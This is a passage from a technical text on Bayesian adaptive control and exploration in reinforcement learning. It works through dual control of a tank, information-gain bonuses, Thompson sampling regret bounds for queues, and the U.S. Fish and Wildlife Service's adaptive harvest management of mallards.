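The first term is the loss from using an input other than the certainty-equivalent one, −m. The second is the variance that will remain, which equals the expected regret of the final step.

When m = 0.1 and v = 2, one of the starting beliefs in the paper's simulations, certainty equivalence applies an input of −0.1 and leaves a variance of 1.96. The best input is about −0.76. It adds 0.43 to the loss from control but leaves a variance of 0.93, for a net reduction of 0.60. If m is 5, the best input is −5.01, almost the same as under certainty equivalence, because an input that large already reveals θ.

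For longer problems, Wang, Colin and colleagues repeat the two-step calculation. They compared this approach over ten steps with certainty equivalence, two schedules of added noise, an optimistic method and Thompson sampling. They drew 500 true parameters from each starting belief and ran 500 noise sequences for each parameter. They call the results encouraging but don't expect any of these methods to perform best on every problem.

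Their formula also shows a weakness of short lookahead. If m = 0 and v = 1, the two-step optimum is u = 0. This leaves the belief unchanged, so the planner chooses u = 0 at every step, and the expected regret over ten steps is 10. Applying u = 1.41 once would add 2 to that step's expected regret but reduce the variance to 1/3. Using certainty equivalence from then on would keep the total to at most 6. The two-step planner never does this because it counts the benefit for one later step instead of nine.

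Other methods approximate the cost beyond the next few steps. Edison Tse and Yaakov Bar-Shalom published a method in 1973 that Klenske and Hennig later extended to modern regression models. For each candidate push, the method predicts a path under certainty equivalence, approximates the cost of uncertainty around that path with a quadratic function, and adds this to the cost of the path itself. A numerical search then finds the push with the lowest total. Cervin (1998), in *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, fitted a small neural network to the future cost in a tank-like system whose gain changes over time. The resulting controller did much better than both certainty-equivalent and cautious control.

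An approximate future cost can also give information the wrong value. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a future cost of the form m² + λ·v, where m is the mean and v is the variance. Learning lowers v, but it also moves m, which raises the average of m² by as much as v falls. Reducing v by η therefore changes the expected future cost by (1 − λ)·η. With λ = 2, as in the two-step example above, the agent should probe. With λ = 1, information has no value and certainty equivalence is optimal for that step. With λ = 0.5, the planner makes its input smaller to avoid learning. Exact planning never makes the input smaller for this reason, since an agent can always ignore what it has learned.

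For a general future cost J(m, v), they show that the value of a small reduction in variance is proportional to

∂J/∂v − ½ · ∂²J/∂m²

If this is zero everywhere, certainty equivalence is optimal for the step, even though the input affects how much the agent learns. This bears on Bar-Shalom and Tse's claim from the 1970s that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the control cannot affect the uncertainty of the estimate. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) still states the theorem this way. But Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson report that Derpich and Yüksel found an error in the "only if" half and a counterexample to it.

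For some systems, worst-case planning does not need the table of beliefs. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) gives an explicit formula for the optimal cost in a class of problems that includes a control of unknown sign, as in the noise-free tank. The controller adds a random component only when it needs to learn. *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) applies the approach to systems with a single input. In a simulation of an unstable system, the controller did nothing for three steps because exploring was not yet worthwhile. It then randomised its signal for one step and quickly learned the parameters.

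### Planning in the average model

*EUBRL*'s simple approximation holds the belief fixed while planning. In the tank, this means planning with the average model, which predicts a next level with mean x + m·u and variance σ² + u²·v. Because v never shrinks in the plan, each future step has the same trade-off as the present one, and the solution is exactly the cautious control, however long the horizon. The resulting control is cautious but does not probe, and it can turn off.

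*EUBRL* therefore adds a reward for uncertainty. Its planner uses

(1 − p) · expected reward + p · uncertainty

where p is the current uncertainty about a state and action divided by its maximum. When the agent knows nothing about an action, p is 1 and the estimated reward doesn't count. As data accumulate, p falls towards zero. This differs from the usual practice of adding a bonus to the estimated reward, which may itself be badly wrong at the start.

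For S states, A actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor γ, the method has a regret of at most order

√(S·A·T) / (1 − γ)^1.5 + S²·A / (1 − γ)²

up to logarithmic factors. The regret here compares discounted future values at each step, as in Song and colleagues' work. The Bayesian version of the result also requires a prior under which uncertainty falls as 1/√N after N visits. The first term matches the best possible rate, but it dominates only after about S³·A/(1 − γ) steps. With 100 states, five actions and γ = 0.99, that is 500 million steps. The bound also grows with the number of states and actions, so it says little about how fast an agent could learn if a single number set all the probabilities.

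### What happens when an agent gets paid for information

A common bonus is the information gain, the expected drop in the entropy of the belief. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a push in the tank, the information gain is

½ · log(v / v′) = ½ · log(1 + u²·v/σ²)

Caron and colleagues add this bonus to the ordinary reward with an adjustable weight. They prove that the bonus approaches zero as the agent becomes certain about the environment. Bonuses for prediction error lack this property, because a noisy state keeps producing errors even when the agent knows it well.

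In the tank with x = 1, m = 0, v = 1 and σ² = 0.25, a weight of 0.82 makes a myopic agent push by 0.40, the best probe with two steps left. But the agent makes the same push on the last step, when it has no use for the information. It also makes that push when the level is already at the mark, where with two steps left it costs 0.16 and saves only about 0.07. The information gain depends on u, v and σ², whereas the value of the information also depends on x and the number of steps left.

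*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) identifies the bonuses that can never cause such mistakes. A bonus is guaranteed to leave Bayes-optimal behaviour unchanged in every problem if and only if it has the form

γ·φ(h′) − φ(h)

where h is the agent's history, h′ is the history one step later, and φ is any function of it. Over a long run, the discounted bonuses cancel until only the starting value of φ remains, and that is the same for every policy.

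A plain reduction in entropy, H − H′, doesn't have this form when γ is below one. It can be written as

H − H′ = (H − γ·H′) − (1 − γ)·H′

The first part has the safe form, with φ equal to minus the entropy. The second part is a penalty at every step for the remaining uncertainty. An agent with this bonus will therefore give up task reward to remove uncertainty, even if what it learns makes no difference to its task.

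The bonus can also shrink too quickly. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) studies active inference, an approach from neuroscience in which agents choose actions partly for their expected information gain. After N visits, the information gain shrinks as 1/N, but the amount by which the agent may undervalue the best action shrinks only as 1/√N. After 10,000 visits, these rates are 0.0001 and 0.01. If bad luck made the best action look poor, the bonus is soon too small to make the agent try it again. If the bonus's weight doesn't grow with the number of episodes, there is a constant probability that the agent stops taking the optimal action, and its regret grows linearly. *EUBRL*'s uncertainty term shrinks as 1/√N, so it doesn't have this mismatch.

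Information gain does help if the goal can change. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* also considers an adversary that picks each new reward function after seeing the agent's data. Against this adversary, Bayes-UCBVI has regret of at least order K/log K over K episodes, which is almost linear. Bayes-UCBVI measures uncertainty only about the value of the current goal. A suitably calibrated information bonus does better because it reflects uncertainty about the whole model. Older confidence sets for the transition probabilities can also handle changing goals.

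Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *Bayesian κ-Explorer for Minimax Model Estimation in MDPs*, drop the task reward and aim to minimize the largest error anywhere in the estimated model. Their agent plans in the average model, and its only reward is the posterior variance of each state-action pair, raised to a power κ. Assuming the agent can keep visiting every pair, they prove that the way it divides its visits approaches the best division for a smoothed version of this aim at a rate of about T^(−1/3).

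Gu and colleagues tested the method with 20 random seeds on three small simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, driving a car up a hill and running a taxi. With up to 100,000 observations, or 300,000 for the car, every setting of κ ended with a lower worst-case error than all five rival methods. The largest setting, 100, wasn't always the best. They suggest that in the pendulum task it may have made the agent rush towards the most uncertain states with strong pushes, and so collect too little data on gentler pushes.

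## A queue with an unknown arrival rate: why one shared parameter speeds up learning

An agent that uses Thompson sampling explores only because the models it draws from its posterior vary. It never calculates the value of an observation. Gopalan and Mannor analysed how often Thompson sampling leads to wrong actions when a few parameters determine all the transition probabilities, with a queue as their main example.

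Packets wait in a buffer for a server. At each step, a new packet arrives with unknown probability θ. The operator chooses slow service, which finishes a waiting packet with probability 0.3, or fast service, which finishes one with probability 0.8 but carries a larger penalty. Each finished packet earns a reward, and each waiting packet incurs a penalty. The state is the number of packets in the buffer, and the operator learns about θ from changes in that number.

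Suppose θ is 0.3 and the operator wants to rule out 0.5. While packets are waiting and the buffer has room, each step adds an average of 0.049 to the log-odds for the true value under slow service and 0.053 under fast service. When the queue is empty, only an arrival can change its length, and the average gain rises to 0.082. The operator therefore reaches average odds of 20 to 1 in about 60 steps or fewer. Buffer size hardly matters, because each step provides evidence about the same θ whether the queue holds 3 packets or 3,000.

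### Drawing a model each time the queue empties

Gopalan and Mannor's version of Thompson sampling repeats four steps:

1. Draw one model from the current posterior.
2. Compute the policy with the highest average reward in that model.
3. Follow this policy until the system returns to its start state, such as an empty queue.
4. Update the posterior with every transition observed on the way.

The agent follows one policy between returns, so each stretch is an independent sample of what that policy does. This makes the evidence easier to analyse, but a return can take a very long time. Suppose the true arrival rate is 0.5 and the operator draws a model in which slow service is best at every queue length. The queue then grows by 0.2 packets per step on average. If the buffer holds 50 packets, it fills up and takes more than 10¹⁸ steps on average to empty again. The operator can't draw a new model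 until it does.

In another version, from *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues, 2017), the agent draws again once it has followed its current policy for one step longer than it followed the previous policy, or once it has doubled its number of visits to some state-action pair. In Gimelfarb and Kim's version, the agent draws at every step.

### How fast a wrong model loses weight

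Let b_t(θ) be the posterior probability of a model after t steps. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to each observed transition. Compared with the true model θ*, a rival θ therefore has log-odds of

log [ b_t(θ) / b_t(θ*) ] = log [ b_0(θ) / b_0(θ*) ] − Σ_i log [ p_θ*(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i) / p_θ(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i) ]

The last sum runs over all the steps so far. Gopalan and Mannor sort its terms by the policy in use at each step, and then by state. Suppose the agent has followed policy c for V_c steps in total. If V_c is large, it spent close to the long-run share μ_c(s) of those steps in state s, and the next states appeared about as often as the true model predicts. The average term for policy c is then close to

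D_c(θ) = Σ_s μ_c(s) · KL( p_θ*(· | s, c(s)), p_θ(· | s, c(s)) )

This is the weighted KL divergence from the print shop: the evidence against θ that one step of policy c gives on average. Adding up over policies gives

b_t(θ) ∝ b_0(θ) · exp( −Σ_c V_c · D_c(θ) )

Real records fluctuate around these averages. Gopalan and Mannor prove that the fluctuations grow only slightly faster than √V_c, so evidence that grows in proportion to V_c eventually outweighs them.

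For the true model, D_c is zero under every policy, so the exponent in its weight stays at zero while the weights of the other models can only fall. In this approximation, the true model's posterior probability never drops below its prior. If the agent starts with 190 equally likely models, each draw has at least a 1 in 190 chance of picking the true one. The agent therefore keeps returning to the optimal policy c*, and the time it spends using that policy grows in proportion to t.

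Any rival that c* can distinguish from the truth now loses weight exponentially, so the agent draws that rival only a limited number of times, however long the agent runs. A confusing rival matches the true model under c*, so D_c*(θ) = 0. The agent collects evidence against a confusing rival only when the agent draws a wrong model and follows a wrong policy.

Suppose the print shop's machine is bad and the confusing rival is a failure rate of 0.1. Each day under the policy of running the machine lowers the log-odds of the rival by about 0.12. If the shop starts from equal beliefs, the odds in favour of the rival after V such days are about exp(−0.12·V), which is also roughly the chance that the shop draws the rival next. The shop follows this policy only when it draws the rival, so it tests the machine less often as evidence accumulates, without needing a testing schedule. It spends about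 40 of the first 1,000 days under the wrong policy, and about 99 of the first million. At 6.9 lost per day, the regret is roughly 280 and 680, respectively. Each tenfold increase in time adds about 20 days of testing.

The log T is roughly the amount of evidence an agent needs against each wrong model that it could confuse with the true one. That much evidence lowers the model's posterior probability to about 1/T, so the agent draws it about once in T draws, which adds almost nothing to the total.

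### The theorem and its constant

Gopalan and Mannor prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all sufficiently large T, the agent takes a non-optimal action on at most

B + C · log T

of the first T steps. B depends on δ, the prior and the environment, but not on T.

The theorem requires the start state to recur in the true environment under the best policy of every candidate model, which fails if the agent can enter a trap. The prior must also contain a grain of truth, which means it gives the true model positive probability if there are finitely many candidates, or puts enough probability close to θ* if the parameter is continuous. No single transition may shift the log-odds by more than a fixed amount, so no candidate can assign zero probability to a transition that can really happen. Models with the same optimal policy as the true one must also keep a minimum posterior probability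 as long as the record looks typical. Gopalan and Mannor show that this always holds for finitely many models. They assume a unique optimal policy only to simplify the statement.

C measures how much time the agent may need to spend on wrong policies before it rules out all the confusing rivals. The agent stops using a wrong policy once it has about log T of evidence against every confusing rival for which that policy is best. It keeps using the other wrong policies until it has ruled out their rivals too. C · log T is the largest total time on wrong policies that any order of elimination could produce.

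C depends on how much the policies reveal about each other's models. Suppose there are ten wrong policies, each best for one confusing rival. C is 10/Δ if each policy gives evidence only against its own rival, at a rate of Δ per step, but only 1/Δ if every policy gives evidence against all ten rivals at that rate. Gopalan and Mannor prove more generally that C falls as more of the wrong policies give evidence against each rival.

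Their bound on the reward actually lost is weaker, at about √T. Even an agent that always follows the optimal policy will by chance earn above or below the average, and over T steps these deviations add up to a total of order √T.

### An experiment with 51 states and two unknown numbers

Gopalan and Mannor tested the method on a queue that holds up to 50 packets and so has 51 states. They compare it to a restaurant that can call in extra chefs. The service speeds were 0.3 and 0.8. Fast service cost 25 per step, each waiting packet cost 1 per step, and each finished packet earned 200.

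The chance of an arrival depended on the length of the queue through a bell-shaped curve with a maximum of 95%. The agent knew the shape of the curve but not its width or where it peaked. Because it knew the shape, it could learn something about the whole curve from an arrival at any queue length. In the true model, the chance of an arrival was about 13% when the queue was empty, peaked near 31 packets, and fell to about 43% at 50.

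The agent started with 190 equally likely candidates, one for each combination of 19 positions and 10 widths. Gopalan and Mannor compared it with UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010. An agent using UCRL2 keeps a confidence interval for every transition distribution and follows the best policy for the most favourable MDP that fits inside all the intervals. It narrows the interval for a state and action only when it takes that action in that state, so it learns nothing about arrivals at 11 packets from an arrival at 10.

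Gopalan and Mannor ran UCRL2 and Thompson sampling 1,000 times for up to a million steps, trying four settings of UCRL2's confidence level. Thompson sampling had much lower regret as the horizon grew. They write that this is presumably because it uses the arrival curve.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate that cause, because the two methods also explore differently. An optimistic agent choosing among the same 190 models would have been a closer match. Some of the advantage in the queue may come from sampling itself, since Ouyang and colleagues gave Thompson sampling no structure to exploit and it still beat optimistic algorithms on a benchmark and on randomly generated MDPs.

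The experiment also seems to violate one of the theorem's conditions. The true width was 0.3 times the number of states, but the candidate widths were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on, so none of the 190 models was exactly right. The agent then settles on the candidates that fit best, and its regret stays low in the long run only if their best policies are nearly optimal in the true queue.

### One unknown and any number of states

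In an appendix, Gopalan and Mannor return to a single constant arrival rate θ and let the buffer size M be arbitrarily large. With two service speeds, there are about 2^M policies, but the number that are best for some value of θ can be only of order M. This happens, for example, if the best policy switches to fast service above a certain queue length and that length changes with θ.

Every policy tests θ in every state. They show that one step gives evidence of at least a·(θ* − θ)² against a rival θ, where the constant a doesn't depend on the policy. Let δ* be the squared distance from θ* to the nearest value with a different best policy. Thompson sampling then makes a number of wrong choices of order

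log T / δ*

regardless of the number of states. If θ* is 0.3 and the best policy changes at 0.35, then 1/δ* is 400. If it changes at 0.31, 1/δ* is 10,000, although a wrong choice between two such similar models usually costs little.

An agent that treated each policy as a separate arm of a bandit would need about |C| times as many trials, where |C| is the number of candidate policies. For UCRL2, the known bound on regret is of order

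D² · S² · A · log T / g

where D is the diameter, the time needed to get from any state to any other by the best route, and g is the difference in average reward between the best policy and the second best. Doubling the buffer roughly quadruples S², and D grows as well.

The analysis of posterior decay supports a stronger conclusion for this queue. Every policy, including the optimal one, produces evidence about θ, so the agent can distinguish the true value from any other while acting optimally. It should therefore make only a bounded number of wrong choices, and the log T term should disappear.

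### A closed server that hides arrivals

Gimelfarb and Kim prove such a bound for problems in which some actions reveal nothing. In an earlier paper, Kim had required every action to be informative in every state. In Gimelfarb and Kim's first example, an operator decides at each step whether to open or close the entrance to a queue. If the entrance is open, a customer arrives with unknown probability θ, pays a toll R and joins. If it is closed, the operator doesn't see whether anyone came. Each waiting customer costs h per step, and the server finishes serving the customer at the front with probability β.

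The operator may close the entrance when the queue is long, and learns nothing about θ while it is closed. But a customer who joins an empty queue waits 1/β steps on average, at an expected cost of h/β. If h/β is no more than the toll, opening the entrance when the queue is empty is optimal for every θ. The operator therefore sees arrivals again each time the queue empties, unlike the seller, who learns nothing while charging the uninformative price.

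Their general result covers finitely many models and has three conditions:

- Under its own optimal policy, each model settles into a single long-run pattern that doesn't depend on where it started.
- In some state s*, the best action of every candidate model is informative.
- Some fixed policy keeps returning to s*, and an agent that only takes actions that are best under some candidate model visits s* at least as often as that policy does.

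Here s* is the empty queue. The comparison policy opens the entrance whenever there is room, which keeps the queue as long as possible and therefore empty as rarely as possible.

Under these conditions, the agent's visits to s* and its evidence both grow in proportion to time. The expected total posterior probability of the wrong models is at most a·exp(−b·t), for some positive constants a and b. The chance of drawing a wrong model falls just as fast, so the expected losses have a finite sum. Gimelfarb and Kim state this as an average regret per step of order 1/T.

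In Gimelfarb and Kim's test, the queue had room for 40 customers, the toll was 10, the waiting cost was 0.15 and the service probability was 0.3. A lone customer therefore cost 0.50 on average, far less than the toll. The operator treated nine arrival probabilities, from 0.1 to 0.9, as equally likely. Gimelfarb and Kim averaged over 5,000,000 simulated runs and plotted the inverse of the average regret. For large T, this inverse rose in nearly a straight line, as it should if total regret is bounded. They found the same pattern in an inventory problem and a pricing problem.

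The operator keeps learning even about the arrival probabilities that are hardest to tell apart, 0.9 and 0.8. If the probability is 0.9, the best policy with these numbers is to open the entrance only when the queue is empty, which is the case about one step in three. If it is 0.8, the operator should also open with one customer waiting. Each step with the entrance open adds an average of about 0.037 to the log-odds of 0.9 against 0.8. Even if the operator follows only the stricter policy, it gains about 0.012 per step overall and reaches average odds of 20 to 1 after about 250 steps.

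The constants in the proof are much weaker than this. With an arrival probability of 0.9, the queue is empty under the comparison policy on fewer than one step in 10⁵¹. The guaranteed exponential rate is then too small to give a useful prediction for any real queue. The proof uses only the evidence from empty queues and assumes they are as rare as under the comparison policy.

When the queue is empty, nobody is being served, so an unknown service speed can't be learned. Gimelfarb and Kim note that their result extends to such cases if the system always has some chance of reaching an informative state between visits to the empty state.

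### How regret grows with the number of unknowns

No learning rule can be best for every value of the parameter. A rule that assumes θ = 0.3 loses nothing if that is true, but may lose a fixed amount per step otherwise. *Asymptotically efficient adaptive allocation schemes for controlled Markov chains* (Agrawal, Teneketzis and Anantharam, 1989) therefore compares only rules that do reasonably well for every value. It derives a lower bound on the loss of all such rules and constructs a rule that reaches the bound when the set of possible models is finite.

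Their lower bound depends on the same weighted KL divergences as C. It is log T times the least regret a mix of wrong policies can incur while providing enough evidence against every confusing rival. C instead allows for the worst order in which Thompson sampling might eliminate the rivals. The print shop has only one wrong policy, so C equals the coefficient of log T in the lower bound. Where there are no confusing rivals, the lower bound doesn't require regret to grow, which is consistent with Gimelfarb and Kim's result. Graves and Lai (1997), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Choice of Control Laws in Controlled Markov-Chains*, extended the theory from finitely many models to parameters that can vary continuously.

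Gopalan and Mannor, Gimelfarb and Kim, and Ouyang and colleagues proved upper bounds for Thompson sampling that grow as follows.

| What the agent doesn't know | Growth with T |
|---|---|
| Which of finitely many models is true, when every candidate's best action is informative in a state that recurs | Bounded |
| Which of finitely many models is true, with confusing rivals | C · log T |
| d continuous numbers, with a smooth prior | Up to (1 + d/2) · C · log T |
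| Every transition probability | H · S · √(A · T), up to logarithmic factors |

The factor 1 + d/2 appears because a smooth prior gives no single value a positive probability. After k steps, only about 1/√k of the prior in each dimension is still close enough to θ* to fit the data. The region near θ* therefore starts with less weight, and the agent needs more evidence before wrong models become negligible. The factor can be smaller if the optimal policy tests only some of the unknowns. Gopalan and Mannor give an example of an MDP with two states, two actions and four unknown transition probabilities. The optimal policy uses one action in each state, so it tests only two of the four probabilities, and the factor is 2 instead of 3.

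H in the last row is an upper limit on how much the starting state can affect the total cost. Ouyang and colleagues' bound includes a factor of 49, so it takes many steps to become useful. With the experiment's 51 states and two actions, costs between 0 and 1 per step, and H = 1, the bound stays above the largest possible loss until about 250 million steps.

The number of unknowns explains only part of the difference between log T and √T. The logarithmic bounds contain constants such as 1/δ* and 1/g, which become very large when two policies are nearly equally good. Ouyang and colleagues' bound has no such constant and holds on average over the prior. UCRL2 learns a full table, yet it also has a logarithmic bound when the gap g is fixed. The effect of having few unknowns is clearest in the factor that multiplies log T. This factor doesn't depend on the number of states for the queue with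 one unknown rate, but it contains S² for UCRL2.

A small parameter doesn't remove every effect of a large state space. In 2023, Adler and Subramanian, in *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, studied Thompson sampling for queues with no upper limit on their length. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound on regret, averaged over the prior, is

d · h^d · √(A · T)

Here d is the number of queues, not of unknown parameters, and h is the largest number of customers that can join in one step. If h is 2, going from two queues to ten multiplies the bound by 1,280.

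Adler and Subramanian also require the best policy for each candidate model to keep the queues stable under every other candidate. Otherwise, an operator who underestimates the arrival rate might choose slow service and let the queue grow without limit. They check this condition for two systems with unknown service speeds. In one, two servers of different speeds share a queue, and the operator decides when to use the slower one. In the other, a dispatcher sends each arrival to one of two queues. They also cite earlier work on specific queues that achieved constant or logarithmic regret by running scheduled experiments.

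Diaz (2022), in *Information-directed policy sampling for episodic Bayesian Markov decision processes*, obtains a bound that contains neither the number of states nor the number of actions. The agent faces the same unknown MDP in T episodes of N steps each and knows that one of M models is true. If the rewards at each step differ by at most 1, its expected regret is at most

N · √( T · M · E )

where E is the entropy of the prior, which is at most log M. The bound holds for Thompson sampling and for Diaz's own method, information-directed policy sampling. It gets worse if the agent replaces a coarse grid of candidates with a finer one, even when neighbouring candidates have the same best policy.

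Thompson sampling ignores how much a policy will reveal. Diaz's agent instead chooses the probabilities with which it will use each candidate's best policy, so as to minimise

(expected regret in the next episode)² / (expected information about the model)

The information-directed method allows a larger loss when a policy yields more information. Diaz compared this method with Thompson sampling on a queue with room for four customers, using episodes of five steps and 50 runs for each true model. With four possible arrival rates, regret after 60 episodes was between 0.01 and 0.18 for the information-directed method and between 0.04 and 0.23 for Thompson sampling. The difference was statistically significant for three of the four rates. Both methods did far better than the theoretical bound, which for this test is about 91 times the range of rewards at a single step.

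Regret was higher when the service speeds were unknown instead. The agent considered three pairs of slow and fast speeds, and its regret after 100 episodes was as follows.

| True speeds | Information-directed | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 2.75 | 4.17 |
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 3.20 | 7.61 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 3.65 | 4.19 |

The last difference was not statistically significant. The same bound covers both methods, so it can't explain why one did better in the other two cases.

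## Ducks and finches: managing wildlife with several rival population models

Gopalan and Mannor's theorem assumes that the candidate models include the true model or one very close to it. Wildlife managers can't count on that, because any model of an animal population is a rough summary. They also get much less data than the operator of a queue, who sees something new at every step. A duck manager gets one count of the whole population per year.

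The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which limits the hunting of migratory birds in the United States, has worked under these conditions since 1995. It chooses each year's duck hunting rules by a method called adaptive harvest management. Its report *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2000) describes the original version, which used four rival models of the mallard population. Mallards are a large share of the ducks that American hunters shoot, and managers have long used them to gauge the state of many other species.

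### Ducks, ponds and hunting seasons

The state consists of the number of mallards breeding in the middle of the continent and the number of ponds on the Canadian prairies in May. Ponds fill and dry up with the weather, and they affect how many young the ducks raise. In May 2000, the Service estimated 10.5 million mallards and 2.4 million ponds.

An action is a package of season lengths and daily limits. These were the 2000 packages for the Mississippi Flyway, one of four migration routes with their own rules, and the share of adult male mallards that the Service expected hunters to take across the continent.

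| Package | Season | Ducks per day | Expected harvest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | None | None | 0.9% |
| Very restrictive | 20 days | 3 | 5.3% |
| Restrictive | 30 days | 3 | 6.7% |
| Moderate | 45 days | 6 | 11.1% |
| Liberal | 60 days | 6 | 13.1% |

The expected harvest rate for a closed season isn't zero because Canadians would still hunt. The Service controls the rules but not the weather or the hunters, so each rate is uncertain. The standard error for a liberal season was 3.2 percentage points, more than the difference between the liberal and moderate rates. The Service dropped the very restrictive package in 2003, partly because its expected harvest rate was not significantly different from the restrictive package's.

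The reward is the number of ducks harvested, added up over the long term. In 2000 the Service also reduced the value of a harvest if it expected fewer than 8.7 million mallards the following year, and the reduction grew with the shortfall. Solving the MDP gives a package for every state. Here is part of the solution for the 2000 season in the three flyways west of the Atlantic Flyway:

| Mallards | 3 million ponds | 5 million ponds |
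|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million | Very restrictive | Restrictive |
| 6.0 million | Restrictive | Moderate |
| 6.5 million | Moderate | Liberal |
| 7.5 million | Liberal | Liberal |

With 10.5 million mallards, the choice for 2000 was the liberal hunting regulations. In the Service's simulations, this strategy gave an average harvest of 1.29 million ducks a year and an average population of 8.05 million.

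### Two disagreements, four models

Biologists disagreed about how hunting affects the total number of ducks that die. If hunting deaths are additive, they add to natural deaths without reducing them. If they are compensatory, fewer ducks die of other causes, because some of the ducks shot would have died anyway or because the survivors have more food and space.

The other disagreement was about how strongly crowding reduces the number of young raised per adult duck, an effect called density dependence. If the effect is strong, a population thinned by hunting breeds faster and soon recovers.

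Combining the two answers to each question gives four models. The additive model with weak density dependence leads to the most cautious hunting rules, and the compensatory model with strong density dependence leads to the most generous. The Service gave each model a probability, which it calls a weight, and set all four weights to 25% in 1995.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service describes a yearly cycle in which it picks the best package for the current state and weights, and each model then predicts the next population. When the new survey comes in, the Service raises the weights of models that predicted well and lowers the others. These are the published weights for the first six years.

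| Model | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, strong | 0.25 | 0.65479 | 0.53015 | 0.61311 | 0.60883 | 0.92176 |
| Additive, weak | 0.25 | 0.34514 | 0.46872 | 0.38687 | 0.38416 | 0.07822 |
| Compensatory, strong | 0.25 | 0.00006 | 0.00112 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Compensatory, weak | 0.25 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00700 | 0.00001 |

The last update shows how a survey result changes the model weights. In 1999, the additive models with strong and weak density dependence had weights of 0.60883 and 0.38416, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. In 2000 the odds were 11.8 to 1, so by Bayes' rule the 2000 survey result must have been about 7.4 times as probable under strong density dependence as under weak. Multiplying 0.60883 by 7.4 gives about 4.5, and dividing 4.5 and 0.38416 by their sum gives the new weights of 0.92 and 0.08.

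A factor of 7.4 adds 2.0 to the log-odds. The survey estimate for 2000 had a standard error of about 0.3 million ducks. If that were the only source of error, and one model had predicted the estimate exactly, a rival's prediction would have had to be off by about 0.6 million ducks to shift the odds by this factor. The Service also allowed for errors in the pond counts and harvest rates, so the actual gap between the predictions was probably larger.

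The update changed the hunting rules as well as the weights. The Service reports that the 2000 strategy was substantially more liberal than the 1999 one because the evidence for strong density dependence had grown.

### Learning without probing

Ecologists call this approach passive adaptive management. The Service learns from each season's results, but it computes its strategy as if the weights will not change. An active manager would plan in the Bayes-adaptive MDP, where the weights are part of the state, and might choose a package partly to learn more about which model is right.

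The computer code that the Service published in 2000 for mallards in eastern North America shows the difference. It computes the next population under each of eight models and averages the results using fixed weights. This is planning in the average model, which produced caution but no probing in the tank.

Passive management loses less on the question of additive or compensatory deaths than it did for the seller, because the package that gives hunters the most ducks today also provides the most evidence. The two hypotheses differ only in the effect of hunting, so the gap between their predictions grows roughly in proportion to the harvest rate. When the gap is small, the evidence grows with its square. A restrictive season therefore provides about a quarter as much evidence as a liberal one, and a closed season about 1/220 as much.

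Probing can also have little value because the models agree on what to do. For eastern mallards, the population's natural ceiling ranged from 1.23 to 3.49 million birds across the eight models. But when there were more than one million birds, under seven of the models hunting could exceed what even the liberal package would produce. When there were fewer than 400,000, under all eight it should be curtailed. In those ranges, finding the true model would rarely change the decision.

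The fixed-weight method also takes much less computation than treating the weights as part of the state. Even without the weights in the state, the Service ran into severe computing limits on its best workstations when it tried in 2000 to plan for mid-continent and eastern mallards together. It found almost no benefit over two separate plans, since each region's hunters mostly shoot birds from one population.

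### When every model is wrong

The published weights changed suspiciously fast. Biologists had argued for decades over whether deaths were additive, yet a single survey in 1996 moved the odds in favour from even to about 14,000 to 1.

One likely cause is that the calculation assumed too little random variation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, tripling their assumed spread divides the log-odds by nine. The same survey would then have given odds of about 3 to 1. The Service recognised the problem in 2000. It planned to count all sources of variation, including those the models didn't explain, which it expected would make the weights change more slowly.

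The weight on the compensatory model with weak density dependence rose about 700-fold in 1999 and fell back in 2000. If the leading additive model and its assumed errors had been correct, a single survey would shift the odds against it by that much less than once in 700 years. The simplest explanation is that none of the four models, with its assumed errors, described the ducks correctly. In 2002 the Service revised the models extensively, partly because their survival and reproductive rates appeared to be too high.

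What does Bayes' rule do when no candidate is true? Every model's predictions are off by some amount, and the evidence accumulates against the models that are further off. Let m(s, a) be the long-run share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The posterior ends up on the model with the lowest weighted KL divergence from the real environment,

K(θ) = Σ_{s,a} m(s, a) · KL( p*(· | s, a), p_θ(· | s, a) )

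where p* is the true distribution of the next state. Even if the lowest K is above zero, the weight of the closest model still approaches one. A weight of 99% therefore shows only that a model predicts better than its listed rivals. To find out whether it predicts well, managers have to compare its predictions with the counts themselves.

The closest model can also depend on the policy, because m does. Suppose ducks compensate for light hunting but not for heavy hunting, so that 70% survive a year with a restrictive season and 62% survive a year with a liberal one. Suppose also that managers follow 1,000 ducks each year and compare two models, neither of which is right for both seasons.

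| Season | True survival | Compensatory model | Additive model | Average yearly change in log-odds for the compensatory model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | 70% | 70% | 66.5% | +2.8 |
| Liberal | 62% | 70% | 59.5% | −13.3 |

Even with unlimited data and correct use of Bayes' rule, managers who always set restrictive seasons become certain that hunting deaths are compensatory, while those who always set liberal seasons become certain that they are additive.

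Now suppose the managers set liberal seasons when they think the compensatory model is more likely and restrictive seasons when they think the additive one is. Each season then weakens the belief that prompted it. It takes about five restrictive years to reverse the change in belief from one liberal year, so the managers keep switching and set a liberal season about one year in six, however long they continue.

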